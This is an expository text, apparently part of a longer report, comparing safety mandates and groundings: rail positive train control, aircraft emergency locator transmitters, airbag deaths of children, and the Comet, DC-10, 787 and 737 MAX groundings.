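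By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed expected to finish installing PTC one to five years late. On October 29, two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018 for every railroad. The FRA could allow up to two more years to any railroad that met six conditions, which included having installed all the hardware and trained the staff. In mid-2018, PTC was running on 66 percent of the required freight mileage but only 2 percent of the passenger network. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013, since updated) records that the FRA announced full implementation on December 29, 2020, two days before the last possible deadline.

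### Costs and benefits

The FRA estimated in 2009 that PTC would cost $9.5 billion to $13.1 billion over 20 years and would prevent $440 million to $674 million in accident losses. In *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck*, a Mercatus Center paper, Ellig and Horney (2016) quote the agency's conclusion that costs exceeded safety benefits by 20 to 1 and complain that Congress never seriously considered this. An FRA study in 2004 had already found that the safety benefits did not cover the costs, but only one witness mentioned it in six later hearings that touched on PTC.

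An older FRA estimate, which allows a rough comparison with Britain, found that PTC could have prevented an average of seven deaths a year between 1987 and 1997, a rate that would mean 140 over 20 years. At the 2009 prices, that comes to about $70 million to $95 million for each life saved, several times the figure for full train protection in Britain. This leaves out injuries, damage and chemical leaks. But PTC doesn't prevent most deaths on American railroads, because about 95 percent of those killed are trespassing on the track or hit at road crossings.

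Supporters had two main replies. The first was that PTC would help railroads run more trains, burn less fuel and take some freight off the roads. The FRA estimated these benefits at $6.3 billion to $14.1 billion over 20 years. At the higher figure, but not the lower, PTC would pay for itself in that time. The railroads doubted that most of the business benefits existed. According to the Congressional Research Service, those benefits depended on a more advanced system that tracks every train continuously. In 2018 no American railroad covered by the Act was installing such a system, because it cost more and would have made the deadline even harder to meet. The deadline may therefore have led railroads to choose the version with the fewest benefits.

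The other reply was that past accidents are a poor guide to the worst possible one. Graniteville is a small town, and a chlorine leak in a large city could kill far more than nine people. The FRA did add some notorious accidents to its calculation, but it did not claim that PTC's safety benefits alone exceeded its cost. It said that Congress, in passing the Act, had decided that safety warranted the system despite the cost.

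Railroads also needed the money for other work. A transit agency in San Diego expected to pay $60 million to $90 million for positive train control, when its capital budget was about $10 million a year. Five of the 13 commuter railroads that GAO interviewed in 2015 said that money was a problem and that work such as bridge repair was more urgent.

### Accidents while PTC was unfinished

Four serious passenger accidents between 2013 and 2018 happened where PTC was not yet working.

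| Accident | What happened | Would PTC have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, New York, December 2013 | A commuter train took a 30 mph curve at about 82 mph; 4 died | Very likely, since PTC must prevent derailments from speeding |
| Philadelphia, May 2015 | An Amtrak train took a 50 mph curve at 106 mph; 8 died | Yes, according to the NTSB |
| DuPont, Washington, December 2017 | An Amtrak train derailed | Installation was under way |
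| South Carolina, February 2018 | An Amtrak train hit a stationary freight train | Probably, since PTC must prevent collisions; installation was under way |

Only the last two happened after the original deadline. The other two happened during the years needed to develop the system, and railroads would have faced that risk even if they had finished on time.

Simpler equipment could have reduced the risk in the meantime. Since 1947, federal rules had required cab signals or automatic stopping equipment for passenger trains running at 80 mph or more. The track at Chatsworth had neither. In the Bronx, the railroad's equipment kept trains apart but did not limit their speed on curves, and after the crash the FRA ordered the railroad to add speed control. Britain had chosen a simple system for its whole network when it fitted TPWS. The FRA asked Congress for the power to require other technologies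 on particular lines until PTC was ready, but Congress never granted it.

PTC is now fully implemented, but that does not show how many accidents it prevents. The deaths it is meant to prevent come in rare, large crashes. Between 2000 and 2009, annual deaths in train accidents, excluding those at crossings and of trespassers, ranged from 4 to 33, and Chatsworth accounted for 25 of the 27 in 2008. A few years with low death tolls after 2020 would therefore be weak evidence of PTC's effect. The FRA gave an indirect judgment in June 2022, when it told GAO that it no longer needed the power to approve substitutes because PTC was complete and the technology had matured.

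Accidents abroad suggest what might have happened if railroads had met the 2015 deadline with systems that were not ready. After a collision in China killed 40 people in 2011, investigators found that the train control system had not been tested enough. In Spain in 2013, a speeding train crashed and killed 79 people. Its control system was off because it had not been working properly.

### Transmitters that failed in crashes

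Emergency locator transmitters are battery-powered radio beacons that guide rescuers to a wreck. In a small airplane they are usually in the tail, and a switch turns them on when it senses a sudden impact.

In March 1967 a private airplane carrying Alvin Oien, his wife Phyllis and her teenage daughter, Carla Corbus, crashed in the mountains of northern California. Oien set off through deep snow to find help and never came back. Phyllis and Carla lived in the wreck for about two months before they died, and Carla kept a diary. Hunters found their bodies that October, according to Jefferson Public Radio. *Finding Carla* (Nixon, 2016) credits the diary with ending resistance in Congress to a law requiring airplanes to carry transmitters, which Senator Peter Dominick of Colorado, a pilot, had been promoting. The requirement became law on December 29, 1970, as an addition to a workplace safety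 bill. The NTSB attributes it more broadly to numerous accidents in which searchers had trouble finding the airplane.

The federal law passed almost two years before the more famous disappearance that many people believe led to it. An airplane carrying Congressmen Hale Boggs and Nick Begich vanished in Alaska on October 16, 1972, and was never found. AOPA, an association of private pilots, states that the mandate resulted from this accident. The airplane carried no transmitter, and the deadline for fitting one had not yet arrived. *An Act relating to emergency safety devices for aircraft*, a bill from the Alaska Legislature's 1971–72 term, would have required a similar device from September 1, 1972, also before the disappearance. The loss of the congressmen may have made pilots more willing to comply with the federal law.

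Unlike the PTC law, this one named the device. The first specification for the transmitters was dated November 1970, a month before the law passed, so there was no record of how units built to it would behave in real crashes. The NTSB gives the deadline as December 30, 1973, while *New Emergency Locator Technologies*, a trade article (Chambers and Chambers, 1998), gives June 30, 1974. Either way, manufacturers had about three years, and they rushed their products to market. The article lists poor mounting brackets, corrosion, bad workmanship and switches that did not respond to a crash.

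The best figures come from a study for NASA, *Current Emergency Locator Transmitter (ELT) Deficiencies and Potential Improvements Utilizing TSO-C91a ELTs* (Trudell and Dreibelbis, 1990). In 3,270 accidents between 1983 and 1987, the transmitter worked 25 percent of the time. That sample may exaggerate the problem, because it includes only reports in which investigators had filled in a section on why transmitters failed. In the study's wider count of 12,744 accidents, the transmitter worked 32 percent of the time. But when rescuers had to search for the airplane, which is when a transmitter matters most, it worked only 22 percent of the time.

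The transmitter's only purpose was to work after a crash, but the crash itself often disabled it. Among 1,319 failures with a known cause, impact damaged the transmitter in 27 percent and fire in 21 percent. The switch did not sense enough force in 19 percent, and the antenna broke or came loose in 14 percent.

The transmitters also went off when nothing was wrong. From 1984 to 1987 the Air Force's rescue center opened 6,626 missions to trace transmitter signals, and 97 percent were false alarms. A hard landing, corrosion or careless handling could set one off. Rescuers learned to wait for confirmation before searching, which delayed help for people who had crashed.

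Transmitters helped when they worked. Searchers with a signal took about 12 hours on average to find an airplane, and those without one took 50 to 103 hours, depending on whose records the study used. In accidents that required a search, 34 percent of the people aboard survived if the transmitter worked and 19 percent if it did not. From that difference, Trudell and Dreibelbis calculated that transmitter failures caused about 23 deaths a year. A second method, using all accidents, gave 58. Both figures are probably too high, because a crash violent enough to destroy the transmitter is also more likely to kill the people aboard.

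### The better transmitters

In 1985 the FAA issued a revised specification that required a better switch and tougher crash tests, but owners did not have to buy the new model. A panel of experts compared the two specifications and predicted that new units, together with better maintenance, would raise the success rate to 73 percent and cut false alarms by three-quarters. AOPA now cites the 73 percent forecast as the rate in actual crashes.

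Congress complained in a 1986 spending bill that the government was still requiring a device that usually failed, even though a better one existed. In 1987 the NTSB asked the FAA to have every old unit replaced by 1989. FAA's *Emergency Locator Transmitters* (2000) reports that the agency instead issued a 1994 rule requiring the improved model only in new installations, so owners could keep an old unit until it wore out. The FAA interpreted the NASA study as showing that replacing all the old units could have saved 13 to 31 lives a year.

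By then a third generation was available. It transmits on a different frequency, 406 megahertz, with about 50 times the power, and its signal identifies the aircraft. It narrows the search area from about 700 square nautical miles to 28. About 98 percent of activations in 2017 were still false alarms, but rescuers can often identify one by calling the owner.

In 2000 Congress extended the transmitter requirement to most private jets. One had crashed in New Hampshire in 1996, and nobody found it until a forester came across the wreck in 1999. The new law allowed transmitters on either the old or the new frequency. The NTSB had just urged the FAA to require the new one, but the FAA answered that the law now prevented it from doing so. In 2007 the NTSB counted about 180,000 old-frequency transmitters still in use, and in 2009 satellites stopped monitoring that frequency. The old transmitters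 remain legal, although sales ended in 2019. AOPA opposes any order to replace them, because of the cost to owners.

When an airplane crashed in Massachusetts in March 2003, for example, its old transmitter worked, but the signal gave only a rough position. Rescuers took more than 16 hours to arrive, and the pilot, who had survived the impact, died of hypothermia. The NTSB thought a newer transmitter might well have saved him.

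### Which rules lead to which failure

PTC was a national network that cost billions and each transmitter was a small radio, so they differed in much more than the wording of the law. Still, three features of the rules explain much of how the two mandates turned out.

| | PTC | Locator transmitters |
|---|---|---|
| What the law required | Four functions and interoperability | A named device |
| Testing before use | Trials on running trains, then FRA certification | Approval against a specification with weak crash tests |
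| When the equipment was not ready | Congress moved the deadline | Owners installed what was on sale |

The railroad law required a system that performed a list of functions, so a railroad with an unfinished system missed the deadline. An aircraft owner could comply with the transmitter law by buying a transmitter, whether or not it would survive a crash. Naming the device in the law also made later improvements harder, and the 2000 law, which specified the frequencies, is an example.

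Testing probably matters more than whether the law names a function or a device. The law that required TCAS also named a device, but the FAA had to certify it first, and Congress extended the deadline. If the PTC law had listed functions without requiring certification, railroads could have switched on faulty software in 2015 and declared themselves compliant. The tests must also resemble real use. The transmitters had passed their tests, and airbags that later passed theirs still injured some of the people they were meant to protect.

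Whether a regulator can extend a deadline affects how much pressure companies face to install equipment too early. Until October 2015 the FRA could not give the main railroads more time, so they had to prepare for fines while hoping that Congress would act. Some installed hardware before the software was final, and GAO warned that this created its own risks. GAO wanted the regulator to decide case by case, so that only railroads with good reasons for delay got more time. The four largest freight railroads all preferred a single new date. One of them argued that the first company to switch on PTC would suffer its early faults while competitors ran normally. Congress combined the two approaches in 2015.

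Users also notice some failures much sooner than others. A PTC failure can stop trains, so the railroad finds out the same day and has a strong reason to fix it. An aircraft owner may fly for years without knowing that the transmitter doesn't work. In 1989 the FAA tested the crash switches of 24 transmitters installed in aircraft, and 16 failed.

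## How did required airbags come to kill children?

Unlike the early locator transmitters, airbags nearly always worked as designed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the federal safety rules for cars, reported that by January 2009 airbags had saved an estimated 28,244 lives in the United States but had also killed 191 children (*Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons*, 2009). Its count covers deaths in minor and moderate crashes, which the children would probably have survived without the airbag.

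The pressure for airbag rules came from a long political campaign by safety researchers, consumer groups and insurers, not from a single disaster. Car crashes usually kill one or two people at a time, and even tens of thousands of deaths a year rarely produce a focusing event. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) is partly an insider's account of the campaign, since Albaum had been an executive at an insurance company that supported airbags. Research in the 1950s had shown that most people who died in crashes had hit the inside of the car or been thrown out of it. In 1966 Congress set up a federal agency to write safety standards for cars, and its first standards included seat belts.

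Seat belts were already in routine service, the last step on the readiness scale. A lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by 45 percent. But in 1983 only 14 percent of drivers wore one, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 review of the airbag problem. Federal regulators could make carmakers install belts, but laws on wearing them were up to the states. The regulators therefore turned to *passive restraints*, later called automatic restraints, which work without the occupant doing anything. The main kinds were airbags and belts that close automatically.

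### Two decades of reversals

The agency published its first notice about airbags in July 1969. In 1971 it ordered that every new car, starting with the 1976 model year, automatically protect the people in the front seats in a 30 mph crash. Chrysler sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the basic requirement but told the agency to specify its crash-test dummy more precisely.

In the meantime, most cars of the 1974 model year had an ignition interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front buckled their belts. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring it.

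In June 1976 the Department of Transportation reopened the question of requiring automatic restraints and asked for comments on alternatives. After reviewing the comments, it suspended the rule. Early in 1977 it negotiated contracts with carmakers to offer 500,000 cars, probably with airbags, as a trial. A new administration dropped the trial within months and restored the mandate, starting with the 1983 model year. In 1981, under another administration, NHTSA repealed the mandate. Carmakers had planned to comply by installing automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency said it could not conclude that these would have more than minimal benefits.

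Insurers challenged the repeal in court. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious," the legal term for a government decision without an adequate basis. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) reports that the justices agreed unanimously that a flaw in detachable belts was a reason to prohibit those belts, not to drop the whole rule. The Court said the agency should have considered requiring airbags or belts that people could not detach, but did not order it to choose either. The case established that a regulator needs a reasoned explanation to withdraw a rule as well as to adopt one.

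In July 1984, the Department compromised. It required carmakers to phase in some kind of automatic restraint between the 1987 and 1990 model years, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Only one state had such a law in 1984. Many others soon passed one, but not enough to cancel the rule.

The 1984 rule was a performance standard, so carmakers could choose how to meet it, and many first used automatic belts. Then Chrysler made driver airbags standard in its 1990 cars, buyers liked them, and competitors followed. In December 1991, with little debate, Congress required driver and passenger airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in all new light trucks a year later. The carmakers' association accepted the aim but objected to a law that required a specific technology.

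By then, driver airbags had been used widely enough to evaluate. In October 1991 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported that they had cut driver deaths in frontal crashes by 28 percent. Carmakers had put driver airbags in nearly 6 million vehicles of the 1989 to 1991 model years, but passenger airbags in only about 270,000, and nobody published an evaluation of passenger airbags until 1996. Congress had in effect assumed that airbags would work as well on the passenger side, where children sit, as they had on the driver's side.

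### How the bag injures people close to it

When a car hits a wall at 30 mph, the bumper stops at once, but the people inside keep moving until something stops them. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, describes the sequence:

1. For about the first 50 milliseconds, the front of the car crumples while the people inside stay in their seats.
2. During that time, sensors detect the crash, and the airbag bursts out of the steering wheel or dashboard and fills with gas.
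3. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds, the inside of the car slows to a stop, and an unbelted person flies forward into the bag.
4. The person's body pushes gas out through vents in the bag, which absorbs the energy of the movement.

The amount of energy depends on weight and speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

An average man weighs about five times as much as a three-year-old, so at the same speed the bag has to absorb about five times as much energy to stop him. A seat belt would absorb part of that energy, so a bag that has to stop an unbelted man needs more pressure and may need to fill sooner.

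The federal test required the bag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a solid barrier. This made sense when hardly anyone wore a belt. But gas must enter the bag with great force for it to reach the necessary pressure in time, and the force is greatest in the first few inches of the bag's travel. Someone touching the cover, or within two or three inches of it, can be hit by the cover as it bursts open or by the fabric as it unfolds.

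A baby in a rear-facing seat in the front of the car is always in the space where the airbag inflates. Older children, usually unbelted, slid forward into it when the driver braked before the crash. Short drivers often sat close to the wheel to reach the pedals. In September 1995, a five-month-old girl in California died of head injuries in a crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph, although her parents had belted her rear-facing seat in properly.

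In 1996 the carmakers' association blamed the unbelted test, telling NHTSA that it determined how powerful the inflator had to be. NHTSA pointed out that its standard had always allowed gentler designs, such as inflators with two levels of force or sensors that turn the bag off for a child. There is evidence for both positions. European drivers mostly wore belts, and no European rule required airbags to protect unbelted people. Bags there were often 30 to 50 percent smaller, and small European studies found none of the serious injuries that Americans were reporting. But some American companies had also made their bags less dangerous under the old test, for example by setting them deeper in the steering wheel. The test gave companies no reason to build a safer bag, though they were free to do so, because until 2000 the standard did not use a dummy of a child or a small woman.

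### Who had warned of the danger

According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a later proposal to permit weaker bags, carmakers raised the possibility of airbag deaths in 1969, at the agency's first public meeting on automatic restraints. Engineers published laboratory studies on children close to an inflating bag in 1972 and 1974. Several carmakers reported good results in the 1970s from inflators with variable force, and in 1981 a research contractor built and tested them for NHTSA.

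Regulators considered the danger to children but expected it to be small. NHTSA concluded in a 1980 report that airbags would, on balance, give small children substantial protection. In its 1984 analysis, the agency compared the airbag to a life-saving drug with side effects for a few people, and accepted that some children could be at greater risk from the bag than from the crash. The Department of Transportation cited its lack of experience with the possible solutions as one reason not to require airbags that year. When Congress required them in 1991, carmakers had barely begun to use those solutions.

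Ford warned about children again when it asked for more time to develop passenger airbags. NHTSA agreed in 1987 to delay automatic protection on the passenger side for cars with a driver airbag. Ford expected to solve the problem during the delay but did not. Albaum notes that no manufacturer held back its passenger airbags because of the danger to children. By 1995, 90 percent of new cars had passenger airbags.

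In December 1991, the month the airbag mandate became law, NHTSA warned parents not to put rear-facing child seats in front of a passenger airbag. Its tests had shown the danger before any infant was hurt. The next year, the carmakers' association asked for a label warning of serious or fatal injury to people close to the steering wheel. The Insurance Institute opposed the request, partly because sitting close to the wheel was dangerous in any crash. Labels about rear-facing seats became compulsory in cars built after August 1994.

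### The deaths and the lives saved

NHTSA sent investigators to crashes where an airbag seemed to have killed someone. The table gives the deaths they confirmed.

| Year of crash | Infants in rear-facing seats | Other children | Drivers | Adult passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1992 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1993 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1994 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| 1995 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
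| 1996 | 6 | 19 | 7 | 2 | 34 |
| 1997 | 4 | 27 | 17 | 4 | 52 |
| 1998 | 5 | 27 | 14 | 2 | 48 |
| 1999 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| 2000 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| 2001 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| 2002 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 2003 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 2004–2008 | 3 | 22 | 6 | 1 | 32 |
| Total | 29 | 162 | 92 | 13 | 296 |

Passenger airbags killed 183 of the 191 children, and 138 of those wore no belt or wore one incorrectly. Eight were wearing a lap and shoulder belt.

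Over the same period, airbags saved an estimated 23,127 drivers and 5,117 front-seat passengers, or about 95 people for every person they killed. But almost none of the benefit went to children. In September 1996 the Insurance Institute found that passenger airbags cut front-seat passenger deaths in frontal crashes by 18 percent overall, but that deaths among children under 10 were 33 percent higher than expected. Kahane found that in vehicles with the original airbags, the bag itself caused 42 percent of the deaths of front-seat child passengers in frontal crashes, compared with about a quarter of one percent for drivers.

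About 70 percent of the children killed by passenger airbags were in vehicles from the 1996 model year or earlier, before any carmaker had to install airbags, so the legal mandate did not directly cause most of these deaths. Carmakers had chosen airbags over automatic belts, largely because customers wanted them. But either system had to meet the federal crash standard, which strongly affected how hard the airbags inflated.

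### The remedies

The children's deaths were sudden and visible in a way that the ordinary toll of car crashes had never been. Newspapers reported them in detail, the Senate held a hearing in March 1996, and President Clinton discussed them in a radio address that December. By then NHTSA had announced a plan for quick measures and a redesigned airbag.

Warning labels were the quickest remedy, but they were not enough. In a survey that the Insurance Institute reported in February 1996, 75 percent of households knew that a rear-facing child seat should not go in front of an airbag, but 23 percent of the parents had put one in the front passenger seat.

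Carmakers, insurers and airbag suppliers helped pay for a much larger campaign urging parents to put all children under 13 in the back. Using crash records from three states, NHTSA found that the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26 to 8 percent between 1995 and 2001, and the share of children aged 4 to 7 fell from 33 to 19 percent. The share hardly changed among children aged 8 to 12.

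From January 1998, owners with a good reason could have a switch installed to turn off an airbag, but few did. By late October 1999 NHTSA had approved 57,183 requests but knew of only 11,195 installations. Some dealers refused to do the work because they feared lawsuits.

The change with the clearest effect came in March 1997, when NHTSA let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a sled test. The sled slowed the vehicle over 125 milliseconds, much more gradually than a wall would, so a weaker airbag could pass. The agency feared that weaker airbags would fail to stop some unbelted adults, and thought deaths among them might rise by as much as 16 percent. Its head, Ricardo Martinez, later told Albaum that the agency had been willing to lose the lives of some young adults to save children. The agency also worried that the public would turn against airbags altogether if they kept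 killing children.

Almost every new model switched to the sled test within two years. On average, the peak pressure in the bags fell by 13 percent, and on the passenger side the pressure rose 18 percent more slowly. Kahane compared the number of children airbags killed for each billion years of vehicle use:

| Vehicles | Period | Child deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|
| Original airbags | 1990–1997 | 887 |
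| Original airbags | 1998–2003 | 353 |
| Airbags approved with the sled test | 1998–2003 | 62 |

The rate in vehicles with the original airbags fell by 60 percent, although the bags had not changed. Most of the drop was probably because parents moved children to the back and buckled them up. In the later period, the rate in vehicles approved with the sled test was 83 percent lower still. Owners of newer cars may have been more careful with their children, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. Despite fears of harm to adults, drivers' risk of death in frontal crashes stayed the same, with a margin of error of about 5 percent either way.

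In May 2000 NHTSA extended the standard to protect smaller people, adding tests with dummies of a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman. For children, the passenger airbag must either turn itself off or inflate gently enough not to cause serious injury. To test gentle inflation, engineers set off the bag with an unbelted child dummy against the dashboard, where braking might throw a real child. Carmakers began phasing in these advanced airbags in September 2003.

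The most disputed part of the rule was the speed of the unbelted crash test. Consumer groups wanted to return to 30 mph to protect adults without belts. Carmakers, the Insurance Institute and the National Transportation Safety Board preferred 25 mph because they thought the higher speed might force companies to make the bags more powerful again. A person moving at 25 mph has about 31 percent less kinetic energy than at 30 mph, though the speed is only about 17 percent lower. NHTSA chose 25 mph as an interim limit.

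By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles of the 2004 model year or later. Most of the improvement came before the advanced airbag rule took effect. Passenger airbags killed 62 children in vehicles from the 1995 model year, 9 in those from 1998 and 1 in those from 2003. Newer vehicles had spent less time on the road, but the death rate per year of use also fell steeply.

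### What the delay cost and what it taught

On one reading, the long fight over airbags led to many more deaths than the airbags did. NHTSA estimated in late 1996 that airbags of the time, if fitted in every car and light truck, would save about 3,040 people a year and kill about 150, including 128 children. The 1971 rule would have required automatic restraints from the 1976 model year, but airbags for both front seats did not become nearly universal in new cars until about 1995. At a net 2,890 lives saved a year, a 19-year delay would mean about 55,000 lives lost.

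That figure is probably much too high. It assumes that the airbags of 1976 would have been as good as those of 1996, and that carmakers would have chosen them over automatic belts. There were also fewer cars and light trucks on the road in the 1970s. The 1981 repeal alone may have caused few additional deaths, because carmakers were planning to use detachable belts, which turned out to save few lives. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) criticizes the struggle for a different reason, concluding that it led to compromised rules that gave less benefit for their cost than the alternatives.

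Airbags also saved fewer people than their supporters had promised. In 1984 NHTSA expected an airbag alone to reduce front-seat deaths by 20 to 40 percent, but in 2001 it estimated the reduction for drivers at 14 percent. An airbag with a lap and shoulder belt reduced driver deaths by 51 percent, mostly because of the belt. Driver belt use in a survey of 19 cities rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 51 percent in 1991, as states passed belt laws and carmakers installed automatic belts. By 2000 NHTSA estimated that belts were saving 9,500 lives a year, while airbags had saved about 5,300 in total since 1986. The greatest benefit of the 1984 rule may therefore have come from the state laws it encouraged. If states had passed them in the 1970s, those laws could have saved many people with equipment already in their cars.

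The other reading is that the delay gave engineers and regulators time to learn, but the final mandate did not use what they had learned. The evidence better supports this explanation of the children's deaths. By 1991 researchers had known about the danger for almost 20 years and had built inflators that reduced it. Half of drivers were wearing belts, which weakened the case for designing every bag around an unbelted man. Yet the unbelted crash test stayed at 30 mph, and the rule implementing the 1991 law allowed the safer designs but did not require them.

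The delay also produced less practical experience than its length suggests. General Motors sold up to 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976. If passenger airbags in those cars had killed children at the rate of the early 1990s, there would have been about one death per century. At that rate, the 500,000-car trial that the Department canceled in 1977 would have had about one death every two years, perhaps more because fewer children wore belts or rode in child seats then. A few such deaths might have led to a test with child dummies long before passenger airbags reached millions of cars.

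Carmakers and regulators acted sooner with side airbags, which protect people in side collisions. No law required these airbags. After tests in the late 1990s suggested that they might injure children, NHTSA asked the industry in May 1999 to propose safety standards. By August 2000, before anyone had reported a serious injury, a group led by the Insurance Institute had published procedures for testing the airbags with dummies of children and small adults. In 2003 the Institute found that side airbags protecting both the head and the chest cut driver deaths in driver-side collisions by 45 percent.

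## What do regulators do when no fix exists?

Engineers had built gentler airbags years before carmakers used them, but other disasters expose a fault that has no fix ready. The regulator must then either stop the activity or let it continue at a known risk. The table compares four airliners that regulators grounded.

| Aircraft | Cause when the stop began | Length of the stop | Condition for flying again | Cost |
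|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Unknown, then found within months | Four and a half years | A redesigned fuselage | The original model never returned to airline service |
| DC-10, 1979 | Largely known | 37 days in the United States | Inspections and an end to a damaging maintenance method | 138 American aircraft idle |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Unknown, and never fully established | 100 days | A modified battery inside a steel enclosure | $2.8 million to modify the six American aircraft, plus lost flights |
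| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Largely known | 20 months in the United States | New software, wiring changes and pilot training | About $18.6 billion, by Boeing's estimate in January 2020 |

The DC-10 is the simplest case. In May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines jet as it took off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. Investigators found that mechanics had cracked the engine's mounting by removing the engine and its support in one piece with a forklift. Airlines could look for similar cracks and stop using the forklift, so the aircraft needed no new technology.

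The British airline BOAC stopped flying the Comet twice. It withdrew its fleet voluntarily after one broke up near Elba in January 1954, killing 35 people. A committee could not find the cause but thought fire was the most likely one. Engineers made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could think of, and flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Engineers then put a fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of flight. It split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, which showed that the cause was metal fatigue in the cabin, which none of the earlier changes had strengthened.

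### The 787: containing a fire nobody could explain

On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. Both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day. The FAA then grounded the six American ones, and authorities in other countries issued similar orders. These decisions grounded every 787 that Boeing had delivered, 50 aircraft at seven airlines, according to AIN's *NTSB Finding Adds Wrinkle to 787 Battery Probe* (2013).

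Boeing had predicted that a cell in the battery would release gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) points out that the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. That is about one failure every 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

A short circuit in one of the battery's eight cells produced heat that spread until the whole battery was burning. Boeing had assumed that a shorted cell would release smoke without setting off its neighbors. Its evidence included a 2006 test in which engineers drove a nail into one cell of a development battery. That battery differed from the final design, and the test did not reproduce the most severe conditions possible in service.

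The FAA's grounding order did not name a remedy. It told airlines to modify the battery system, or take other action, by a method that the agency approved. Boeing proposed changes at three levels:

1. Better insulation around each cell, a narrower voltage range and stricter manufacturing checks would make a cell less likely to fail.
2. More insulation between the cells would make a failure less likely to spread.
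3. If the whole battery failed anyway, a sealed steel enclosure would hold it, and a titanium duct would carry the heat and gas outside the airplane.

On March 12, less than two months after the grounding, the FAA approved a plan for testing these changes. According to Airport Technology, the plan had pass/fail criteria and specified what engineers should measure and how. Boeing (2013) told investors and customers that completing each step would lead to approval to resume flights.

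The FAA approved the changes on April 19. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) took effect a week later and replaced the grounding order with a requirement to install the new equipment. Modifying United Airlines' six aircraft cost $2.8 million, or about $470,000 each, according to DW's *FAA clears Dreamliner fix* (2013).

Investigators still did not know why the cells had shorted. The NTSB's final report, 19 months later, traced the Boston fire to one of two cells, but heat had destroyed the evidence of what went wrong inside it. The agency found possible causes in the factory, including wrinkles in the cells' windings and stray metal particles. FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese investigation of the second failure also found no specific cause.

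The Comet returned to service after its first crash, and the 787 after its battery failures, with the cause still unknown. The Comet's engineers had to guess the cause correctly, because nothing could contain a bursting cabin. Boeing's engineers could make a battery fail in a laboratory and check that the enclosure held, whatever had started the failures in service. In January 2014, a cell failed in a 787 parked in Tokyo. The failure did not spread to the other seven cells, and the smoke vented outside the airplane. One event is limited evidence, but the airplane was safe even though the measures to prevent a cell failure had not worked.

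### The 737 MAX: a known cause and a longer stop

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the airplane had two. It could also act repeatedly, moving the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time.

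On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots repeatedly countered it but eventually lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to switch off a stabilizer that moves by itself. The order did not mention MCAS. Boeing began rewriting the software while airlines kept flying the plane.

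That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency was relying on pilots to prevent them until the software was ready. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators did so the day after that. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes.

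Boeing expected to finish the software within weeks, but the review grew. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight computer could also move the stabilizer dangerously. Boeing redesigned the system so that two computers check each other. Regulators then questioned whether wires to the tail were far enough apart. Boeing also dropped its position that pilots did not need simulator training. The pandemic made it harder to bring test crews together.

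The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and turns off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA let the MAX fly again on November 18, 2020, after 616 days. European regulators followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

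The MAX's grounding lasted six times as long as the 787's, even though investigators understood the cause of the MAX crashes much better than the cause of the 787's battery fires. This was partly because the crashes had discredited the original approval. The FAA had to re-examine what Boeing had told it about the flight controls, and foreign regulators no longer wanted to rely on the FAA's judgment. The 787's fires had also exposed a mistake in certification, but they had killed nobody, and the FAA could judge whether the plane was ready to fly again by its battery alone.

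### The drilling moratorium of 2010

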